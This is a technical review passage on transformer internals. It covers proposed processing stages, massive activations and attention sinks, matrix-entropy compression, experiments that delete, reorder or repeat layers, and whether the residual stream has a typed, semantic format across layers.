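Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages after studying five families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.2, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins pieces of words and names into units | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
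| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning do best, but predictions are still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes poor candidates | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens take over, and feed-forward outputs lengthen |

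In Pythia 2.8B, for example, a head in layer 2 attends from the last piece of a long word such as "refurbishments" to its first piece. The evidence for the second stage comes from a probe that uses the hidden states of a word shared by two sentences, such as "bank", to predict whether it means the same in both. The probe is most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still shows great uncertainty about the next token. Information about the word's meaning is therefore available well before the next-token prediction becomes confident.

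Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead define three phases by the massive activations. In the "mix" phase, the first 20% of the depth, heads spread their attention over many tokens and mix information between them. In the "compress" phase, from 20% to 85%, the first token has massive activations, many heads use it as a sink, and the hidden states seem to collapse into very few directions. In the "refine" phase, the last 15%, the hidden-state norms of the first token and the other tokens become more similar, and heads attend to specific positions such as the previous token. These ranges are approximate, and in some models mixing lasts for only one layer.

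The two accounts disagree about the middle of the network. Lad and colleagues place the change from building features to forming predictions around the midpoint, well inside the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that next-token predictions improve mostly in the later part of that phase, but they don't count this as a boundary because no massive activation appears or disappears there. Their phases therefore match massive activations partly by definition.

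### How one long token lowers the entropy of a whole text

The evidence for compression comes from a measure called matrix-based entropy. Stack the hidden states of a text's tokens at one depth as the rows of a matrix X. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r give the strength of X along r perpendicular directions, where r is the rank. The share of direction j and the entropy are

pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²)

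H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_r log₂ p_r)

The entropy is 0 if all the hidden states lie along one line, and log₂ r if they use all r directions equally. The hidden states of a 512-token text span at most 512 directions, so their entropy is at most 9 bits. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reported that entropy falls in the middle layers of transformers that predict the next token, and left the cause to future work.

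Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single very long token is enough to cause such a fall. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state x₀, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and θᵢ the angle between x₀ and token i's hidden state xᵢ. Let α be the share of R that lies along x₀:

α = (‖x₁‖² cos²θ₁ + ‖x₂‖² cos²θ₂ + …) / R

The theorem states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

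The proof uses the fact that σ₁² is the largest value of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, where ‖Xv‖² is the sum of the squared components of the hidden states along v. If v points along x₀, the first token contributes M to this sum and the other tokens contribute αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

Since the squared singular values add up to M + R, dividing by that total gives a lower limit p on the top share. With c = M/R,

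p₁ ≥ p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

For a given top share, the entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions. As long as p is at least 1/r, this gives

H ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

If a text has 512 tokens, and the first hidden state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others and has no alignment with them, then M is 1,000,000, R is 511 and α is 0. The top share is at least about 0.9995, and the entropy is at most about 0.011 of a possible 9 bits.

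The theorem covers one long token. If there are several, the hidden states could keep as many strong directions as there are long tokens, which would still be very few. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of the two spike tokens point in nearly the same direction, so the second token mostly raises α.

### What the measurements show

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models, from Pythia 410M to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, on 7,500 school maths problems. Entropy fell and sinks appeared at the layer where the norm of the first token's hidden state rose sharply. Results were similar on code, ordinary prose and harder maths, and on single prompts in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. In Pythia, the fall in entropy, massive activations and sinks all emerged at the same training checkpoint.

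Gemma 7B shows that the ratio between token norms matters most. The first token's norm is large from the start, and the contrast appears because the other tokens' norms shrink. Those norms grow again towards the final layers.

To quantify the match, the team correlated layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length with changes in entropy and in the sink rate one layer later. Averaged over models, the correlations were −0.9 for entropy and 0.58 for the sink rate. By the theorem, entropy has to fall when one token becomes long enough, so the measurements of length and entropy overlap. Heads don't mathematically have to attend to a long token, so the sink-rate correlation, though weaker, is more informative about how the model works.

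The same overlap affects the ablation that prevented the start token's massive activation in Llama 3 8B. With the ablation, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. This confirms that the massive activation caused the fall in entropy in that model. In Pythia 410M, a similar ablation removed the compression but left the sinks, so the two parts of the compression phase can occur separately.

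The units of these figures are unclear. The paper's formula does not normalise H and its text gives values in bits, but its graphs are labelled "normalized entropy". *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), which follows the paper's method, divides H by log r, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

What the ablation shows depends heavily on how the entropy value of 0.5 is read. If it is in bits, one direction still holds at least 89% of the total squared length, so the hidden states would be heavily compressed even without the massive activation. If it is a fraction of the maximum, a text of 200 tokens has an entropy of about 3.8 bits, the same as that of an even spread over about 14 directions. The graph labels and the later formula make the second reading more likely.

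### Whether the other tokens are compressed

An entropy near zero doesn't show that most tokens have lost information. In the example with 512 tokens, suppose the 511 hidden states after the first are identical to one another and at right angles to the first. The entropy is then about 0.006 bits. If the 511 are instead at right angles to one another as well, which is as varied as they can be, it is about 0.011 bits. Without the first token, the two values are 0 and 9.0 bits. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes between the two cases when it includes the first token's long hidden state.

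The measure also depends on the length of the text, though a phase of processing should not fade just because the text gets longer. If the first token's vector has 100 times the norm of each of the others and is not aligned with them, the top share is at least 99% with 100 other tokens. With 10,000 other tokens, the theorem's lower bound falls to 50%.

Blocks read the hidden states only after normalisation has given all tokens about the same length. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang, 2026) measured what difference this makes in Qwen3 0.6B, using about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts. The paper reports the effective rank, which is the number of equally used directions that would give the same entropy, after subtracting the average hidden state.

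| Layer | Effective rank, raw | Effective rank, each token normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | 1.06 | 309 |
| Last | 193 | 192 |

A single direction held 99.5% of the variance in the raw states of layer 14. Wang attributes this to massive activations rather than collapse. If only the first token of each text has massive activations, fewer than 1% of the tokens produced this result. After normalisation, the variance was spread over more directions in the middle layer than in the last one.

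Wang took the last layer's states after the model's final RMSNorm, which explains why a second normalisation made so little difference. The final gains may also affect how that layer compares with layer 14. Measurements at two depths in one small model can't rule out a milder dip elsewhere, but the near-total collapse in layer 14 is clearly due to differences in token length.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) excluded the first token by recording only the hidden states of the last token in each 20-token passage. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which nearby hidden states differ. The method compares each hidden state's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to its 2k-th. The 2k-th neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the k-th in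 two dimensions, but only 1.07 times as far in ten.

In four of the five models, including Llama 3 8B, intrinsic dimension had its main peak roughly between layers 6 and 20 of 32, well inside the depth range of the compression phase. Probes for grammar and meaning began to work reasonably well in the same layers. The peak was absent in untrained models and much lower for shuffled text, so it depends on what the model has learned about language.

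Intrinsic dimension and matrix entropy can move in opposite directions without contradiction. Intrinsic dimension compares the same position across many passages and allows for curved structures, while matrix entropy compares all the tokens of a single text and counts linear directions. Even so, a high intrinsic dimension is hard to reconcile with the idea that middle layers discard most of what distinguishes one text from another.

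Matrix entropy can also fall when a text has no meaning to extract. In *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), prompts of 512 random tokens had about the same entropy at every depth early in Pythia's training. At later checkpoints their entropy was progressively lower, mainly near the final layers, which doesn't match the location of the mid-depth valley.

### What embedding and prediction tasks add

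Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression is useful because it keeps high-level context in a few directions and discards redundant detail. In support, they report results on 32 tasks that use hidden states as embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text for uses such as search or classification. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth. Simple classifiers trained on hidden states to answer multiple-choice questions also did best in that range.

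The results differed when models produced answers directly. The team used the logit lens to read predictions from every layer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed largely flat through the first 40 to 60% of the depth, then rose sharply. Perplexity on WikiText fell from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end.

These results show that different tasks work best at different depths, but not that the difference is linked to low entropy. The compression phase covers 65% of the depth, so a peak inside it is weak evidence of a link. The direction that dominates the entropy comes from a nearly constant spike token, so it can't hold the context of a particular text. If classifiers do well in the middle layers, the relevant information must be in the much weaker directions that barely affect matrix entropy.

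The peak in the middle is also in dispute. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. On classification, search and similarity tasks, performance rose at first, dropped or stagnated in the middle, and recovered near the top. The last few layers usually gave the best results. The drop or stagnation occurred at 40 to 60% of the depth, close to where entropy reached its minimum and began to recover.

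They also tested whether embeddings reflect meaning or just shared words. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. A layer passed if the embeddings of the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the third sentence. The pass rate often dipped in the middle layers when the embedding was the average over all tokens, but mostly stayed flat or rose slowly when it was the last token's hidden state.

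Spike tokens may contribute to that dip. The averaged embedding includes the first token, whose hidden state is a very long vector that is the same for every text. Scaling the average to length one normally removes differences in overall size, but when this vector dominates the average, the embeddings of two texts differ mainly in the sums of their other hidden states, which also depend on how many tokens each text has. Repeating the test without the first token would show how much of the dip remains.

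Another of their results doesn't have this problem. They trained probes to identify each token from its own hidden state, and the probes were least accurate around the middle of the network, then partly recovered. Ordinary tokens evidently change format there, whatever happens to the first token. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues found a similar dip in an embedding model in which all tokens can attend to one another, although entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. Ordinary tokens can therefore change this way without the fall in entropy.

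*Variable-Width Transformers* interprets low entropy as wasted capacity. It compares an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model with one whose layers narrow until 75% of the depth and then widen again. In the ordinary model, normalised entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers. The variable-width model avoided this collapse and had a slightly lower loss (2.726 against 2.751), so good predictions evidently don't require the collapse. But the lower loss doesn't show that the ordinary model was wasting its width, because a few spike tokens could produce the near-zero entropy while all the other tokens used the full width.

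### Marking, causing or imitating stages

Massive activations mark stage boundaries better early in the network than late. In the six Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues tracked, the step-up blocks lie at 6 to 19% of the depth, which fits a first phase that ends by 20%. The step-down blocks come after about 94%, well past the proposed boundary at 85%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain that the residual norms of the other tokens start to grow at 40 to 60% of the depth, which reduces their contrast with the spike before the spike disappears. The second boundary is therefore gradual and also depends on residual norm growth. Neither signal marks the change at the midpoint that Lad and colleagues describe.

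The evidence that the signals cause a stage is strongest for the reduction in mixing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the entropy of the attention weights to measure how widely each token spreads its attention, and found that it fell from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. Sinks reduce what heads move between tokens, so this drop is not a measurement artifact. The reduction also depends on the text, since across 20,000 prompts the sinks appeared at the same layer but varied in strength in the middle layers.

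It doesn't follow that the signals cause features or predictions to form at particular depths. Testing that would require removing the massive activations and checking whether the probe for word meaning still peaks in the middle layers and predictions still sharpen near the last layer. Removing them from a trained model can ruin its predictions, so models trained without them, such as the DynamicTanh model, would be better subjects.

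The variable-width model is a partial test, because its entropy doesn't collapse. When read with the logit lens, its predictions changed more gradually than the ordinary model's in the middle layers, then changed rapidly in the final layers as they settled on the next token. A late stage of refinement can evidently occur without an earlier collapse. However, the model's uneven width could itself lead layers at different depths to behave differently.

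The signals could partly distort two of the measurements by Lad and colleagues. They found that heads attend less to nearby tokens in later layers, but a sink reduces attention to nearby tokens even if a head's preferences among the other tokens stay the same. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the last five tokens and then moves 80% of its attention to a sink, scaling down the rest in proportion, the last five tokens receive only 12%.

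They also compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two layers match in their pattern of similarities between tokens, and found blocks of similar layers. Linear CKA, the common form, gives long vectors much more weight than short ones. If the same token's vector is 1,000 times as long as the others in both layers, the result is close to 1 almost regardless of the other vectors. A spike that persists over many layers could therefore make those layers look like one block. Normalising each token's vector before the comparison would show whether the blocks remain.

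The rest of their evidence is much less exposed to this problem. They used only the model's weights, not its hidden states, to identify the neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. The logit lens normalises each hidden state separately, so a first token with a large norm can't affect the reading at another position. The probe for a word's meaning uses only that word's hidden states.

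## Whether layers still have a typed interface

If consecutive layers share a format, a layer should still do useful work on hidden states that normally go to one of its neighbours. Researchers test this by deleting layers, changing their order or running them more than once. Layer numbers below start from one, although those in several of the papers start from zero.

### Deleting and reordering layers

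Lad and colleagues deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models in turn, or swapped it with the next one, without retraining. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model and left its predictions very uncertain. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, so without it the later layers no longer receive the current token in usable form.

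Harmless layer swaps are weaker evidence for a shared format than they seem. If each layer rotates the hidden state by only a few degrees, swapping two neighbouring layers barely changes either layer's input, whatever format they use.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Qi Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes, mainly to Llama 2 7B, but left the first and last few layers alone. From least to most damaging, the changes were running the middle layers in random order, reversing them, running them all in parallel on the same input and averaging the results, skipping them, and replacing them all with copies of the centre layer. The last was by far the worst, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing.

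The middle layers can therefore use hidden states from quite different depths, which supports the idea that they share a format, but they process those states differently. The order of the layers mattered most for school maths and abstract reasoning, where one step has to build on another.

Some of the damage from the copies may be due to vector length. If a layer adds a similar vector on every pass, the sum after 20 passes is nearly 20 times as long as one vector, whereas the sum of 20 independent vectors of the same length is only about 4.5 times as long.

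More recent work finds that newer models tolerate layer changes less well. *No Free Swap* distinguishes between interchange, in which two layers trade places, and replacement, in which a copy of one layer replaces the other. It measures the effect by KL divergence, which is zero if the modified model's predictions match the original's. In GPT-2 Medium, replacement gave a divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, and 2.60 for the first two layers. In Qwen3 8B, the average over 32 pairs was 1.13, and for three other pairs the result was not finite. Interchange was no more harmful than replacement in any model.

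In two Pythia models, the gap between the two tests grew during training, as expected if layers specialise while continuing to accept similar inputs.

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) took every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3 8B and either skipped it or ran it twice. Running layers 19 to 23 twice improved accuracy on questions from six fields of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This is compatible with the result for the centre layer of Llama 2 7B, because every other layer still ran and the repeated layers ran only one extra time.

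Westerhoff and colleagues also reproduced a study in which Li and colleagues (2026) searched for the best arrangement of skipped and repeated layers for each question. In six models, the search corrected many wrong answers. But it tries many arrangements and keeps any that gives the right answer, so some of its successes on multiple-choice questions must be luck. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the arrangements for MMLU-Pro overfitted to the position of the right answer among the options. Undoing a single change to the layers usually made the answer wrong again. They also trained a small network to choose an arrangement from the question alone, and in their own setup its first choice for every model was the ordinary layer order.

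### Whether the step-up block explains the fragile layers

In three models, the layers that tolerate the least rearrangement lie close to those that write or erase the massive activations:

| Model | Layer that writes them | Layers that erase them | Boundaries in the layer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 31 | Two "beginning" and two "ending" layers |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 39 and 40 | Similarity groups: layer 1, layers 2 to 4, the middle, the last one or two |
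| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 35 and 36 | Sharp break at layer 7, gradual change after about layer 26 |

The Llama boundaries come from Qi Sun and colleagues, and the Qwen boundaries from Westerhoff and colleagues. The match is accurate only to within about a layer. For Llama 2 13B, for instance, Sun and colleagues describe three beginning layers, but their similarity groups suggest four.

In Qwen3 8B, accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated run of layers included layers from both sides of the break. Massive activations could explain both cases. Skipping such a run removes the step-up block, and repeating it sends spike tokens through early layers that normally finish before any spike exists. *No Free Swap* found a break in the same place, since two of the three layer pairs without a finite result were layers 6 and 7 and layers 7 and 8. Copying a neighbour over layer 7 removes the step-up block,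 while copying layer 7 over a neighbour creates a second one. For each pair, only one direction of copying failed to give a finite result. Knowing which direction failed would show whether a missing spike or a duplicated one causes the failure.

Losing the spike can be enough to break a model. Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to a few "super weights", and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing these weights caused a catastrophic loss of performance in all five models tested at the published positions. Most of the damage from deleting a whole layer could therefore come from losing a few values.

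But massive activations don't explain every fragile layer. Deleting the first layer ruined all four GPT-2 models, although Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations hardly affects GPT-2. The loss of the extended embedding better explains the damage to these models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that in Llama 3 8B, the first layer writes the start token's massive activation, on which the sinks depend. Deleting that layer would remove both the massive activation and whatever the layer adds to ordinary tokens.

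The layers that erase the spikes seem less critical in these tests. Skipping late layers of Qwen3 8B had little effect on accuracy. If the skipped layers included those that erase the spikes, the prediction at the first token would get worse, but the answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Repairing the hidden state after a deletion

Developers delete layers to make models smaller and faster, and some then correct the hidden state where the layers were removed. *Prune&Comp* (2025) reports that every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increases the magnitude of the hidden state, by more than 70% in one early layer. Deleting a layer therefore leaves later layers with hidden states of smaller magnitude than usual, and compensating for the difference improves performance.

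In *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025), Xinrui Chen, Bai and colleagues instead rescale individual coordinates. A factor that suits ordinary tokens doesn't suit spike tokens, so they first rotate the hidden states to spread the spikes over all coordinates. When they deleted nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the rotation reduced how much the required factors varied between tokens, from 2,138 to 230. The factors are ratios of individual coordinates, so values near zero can inflate them even without spikes. With five of its 32 layers deleted, Llama 3 8B kept 94.15% of its average score on nine question-answering tests with this patch, compared with 90.84% for the best earlier method.

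*Ghosted Layers* (2026) uses a training-free formula to fit a more general linear operator at each gap. Such an operator can translate between formats if they differ only by a linear map.

None of these methods deletes a step-up block and then restores the massive activations. Xinrui Chen and colleagues spread the spikes out and delete the layers whose input and output are most alike, usually those in the middle of the network. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) studies the related problem of compressing single weight matrices, and finds that recovering the super weight is necessary but not sufficient to recover the matrix's normal activations.

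A linear patch would also be a poor substitute for a step-up block, because the block responds to the square of a token's alignment with the spike direction. In the earlier example, the first token was at 60 degrees to that direction and received about 2,600, while a typical ordinary token received about 2.5. A linear map that wrote 2,600 at the first token would write about 81 at the ordinary one. If the ordinary token's other coordinates had magnitude 0.2, normalisation would then shrink them about sixfold.

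One could test this directly by deleting layer 7 of Qwen3 8B and adding the average output of its step-up block to the spike tokens. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the later layers depend mainly on this constant. If it didn't, they also depend on what layer 7 does to ordinary tokens.

### Subtracting the constants and keeping a semantic format

One way to handle the non-semantic signals is to subtract whatever is constant, scale all token vectors to the same length, and study the remainder as information about the text. Massive activations can be replaced by their averages without harming the model, which supports this approach because their text-dependent part evidently isn't needed.

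Subtracting the average spikes works better after normalising the hidden state than before. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest spikes vary between texts by about 141 and 83, while ordinary coordinates are about 0.2. Subtracting the averages from the raw hidden state would leave deviations as large as that variation, and normalising the remainder would still shrink the ordinary coordinates about 13-fold. Normalising first avoids most of this problem because the ratio between the spikes stays nearly the same. After the subtraction, a second normalisation could bring the small remaining coordinates back to ordinary size. The result would show what the residual stream stores at that token, but not what the next block receives, because the blocks never subtract the average spikes.

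The best evidence for a semantic format comes from *Verbalizable Representations*, Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude models. Its Jacobian lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. Adding that vector to a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors carry persistent, abstract content between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

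Interventions show that many different computations use J-lens vectors. The researchers gave the model prompts about France, such as questions about its capital, language and continent, and swapped the vector for "France" with the one for "China". If the format is shared, the same swap should change every answer to the one for China. Across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer became the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers also amplified J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions.

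This is good evidence for a common format, but the format covers only part of what layers pass on. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states. Large constants could lower this figure, because the study's definitions don't treat sink tokens or large-norm directions separately. But constants aren't the whole explanation. In one experiment, the researchers represented each concept by a hidden state minus the average for 100 other concepts, which should remove most constants, and the J-lens vectors still accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance.

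That small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category and name it. When the researchers exchanged only this part of the hidden state, the substituted item ranked among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged the rest. Suppressing the active J-lens vectors sharply reduced accuracy on questions that need several steps of inference, but it left most ordinary text prediction intact. The rest of the hidden state must therefore carry much of the information for routine prediction, in a format that this lens does not read.

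The format isn't identical at all depths either, so the lens needs a different matrix for each layer. Using CKA, the study did find a long middle block of layers across which the J-lens vectors have similar relations to one another. CKA doesn't change if one set of vectors is rotated, so the result shows that these layers arrange meanings similarly, though they may use different directions.

The interventions also left the rest of the hidden state in place, including any constants. They show that one can change the content while the constants remain, but not that layers could use the content without the constants.

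### A format with control fields

Another response is to include the constants in the format. File formats offer a precedent. Many files begin with a few fixed bytes that contain no information about the document, yet a program may be unable to open the file without them. For a hidden state h, the corresponding description is

h = b(layer, token class) + s(layer) · c

where b is a constant vector for spike tokens or for ordinary tokens, s is the typical length of the remaining part at that depth, and c is the content. The formula summarises the findings above and does not come from any of the papers.

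To apply the formula, one would average the hidden states of each token class at each layer to get b, then measure the typical length of the deviations from b to get s. Every hidden state then fits the formula, because c is whatever is left. The formula is informative only if b and s can stay fixed without harming the model and c keeps its meaning from layer to layer. The table applies the four conditions for a typed interface to each term.

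| Condition | Constant b | Length s | Content c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: same format at every token | Fails, since spike tokens need their own b | Fails where lengths vary between tokens | Holds in part, since blocks barely receive it at spike tokens |
| Meaning: stable across layers | Nearly constant between step-up and step-down | Changes with depth | Holds in part, over a band of layers and after translation |
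| Length: carries no message | Fails at spike tokens, where b shrinks c in each block's input | Fails if layers use differences between tokens | Unclear, since tokens deviate from the typical length |
| Removal: can go without harm | Fails if set to zero, holds if set to its average | A wrong value does harm | Does not apply, since c is the text's content |

This description explains more than the previous one. It predicts that layers on the same side of a step-up block are easier to rearrange than layers on opposite sides, which agrees with the break in Qwen3 8B. It also explains why a model still works when a massive activation is replaced with an average value, but not when it is set to zero.

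The term b causes the first difficulty, because the text partly determines a token's class. In Llama 2 7B, the first period becomes a spike token and later ones usually do not, so neither the token nor its position alone is enough to determine b. Programming languages handle a similar situation with types that have several variants and a tag in the data that indicates which variant applies. The spike could serve as the tag, since it is easy to detect. But then the presence of a "constant" would give later layers information about the text, such as where the first sentence ends.

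Attention sinks do not cleanly separate control from content. The sink's own hidden state fits the formula well, since it is almost entirely b. But how much a head uses the sink depends largely on the attending token's c, as with the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, so part of c controls how strongly heads act. In the "catch, tag, release" account, a sink may also send out a tag that varies with the text, which b cannot represent.

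A single s for each layer is also too simple. Figliolia and Millidge found that hidden states with similar directions can differ considerably in length, and adding the same block output to each then changes the direction of the shorter one more.

Xinrui Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence that hidden states of the wrong length hurt performance. After deleting layers and rescaling the coordinates to repair the hidden states, they multiplied those states by a further common factor. Performance dropped dramatically as they varied this factor, even though the next block's normalised input stays the same, so the harm must come from how much later outputs change the hidden state. Since the factor was the same for all tokens, the experiment supports including s(layer) in the format but doesn't show that differences in length between tokens carry information.

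One could add a length for each token and let b depend on the context. Each such addition improves the fit, but if every field in the format depends on the token and its context, we learn little more from the format than that the hidden state is a vector.

### A shared sum without types

A more sceptical response is that the residual stream is just a sum of vectors that nonlinear blocks read, so there are no types to find. Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* provides the main argument, though it concerns linearity and not types. Many interpretability methods rely on the additive structure of the residual stream when they add a vector v that represents some concept. But after v enters the stream, the later blocks compute from a different input:

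new hidden state = old hidden state + v + (changes in the outputs of all later blocks so far)

The last term depends on normalisation, the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward blocks and attention to other tokens. The architecture gives no simple rule for predicting it from v.

The note adds that even in a network without residual connections, each hidden state is a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others. So the fact that a hidden state can be written as a sum doesn't guarantee that its parts have separate effects.

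In a hidden state h = b + s·c, a spike in b shrinks c in the next block's input. This is a strong objection to treating the two terms as independent fields, because changing one field of an ordinary record leaves the others unchanged.

But nonlinearity alone does not rule out a typed interface. A square root function is nonlinear and still accepts numbers in a fixed format. The architecture doesn't determine whether trained layers accept inputs in a common format, so the question is empirical. Hewitt's note is consistent with this. He accepts that adding vectors often works in practice, suggests that residual connections may make additive functions easier to learn, and asks that each method be judged by its own results.

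If layers share no format at all, it is hard to explain why the model still worked when its middle layers ran in random order, or why exchanging a single vector changes a country's capital, language and continent together. But even the stronger exchange failed in 91 of 192 trials, most often where the original concept was only weakly present in the hidden state. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.
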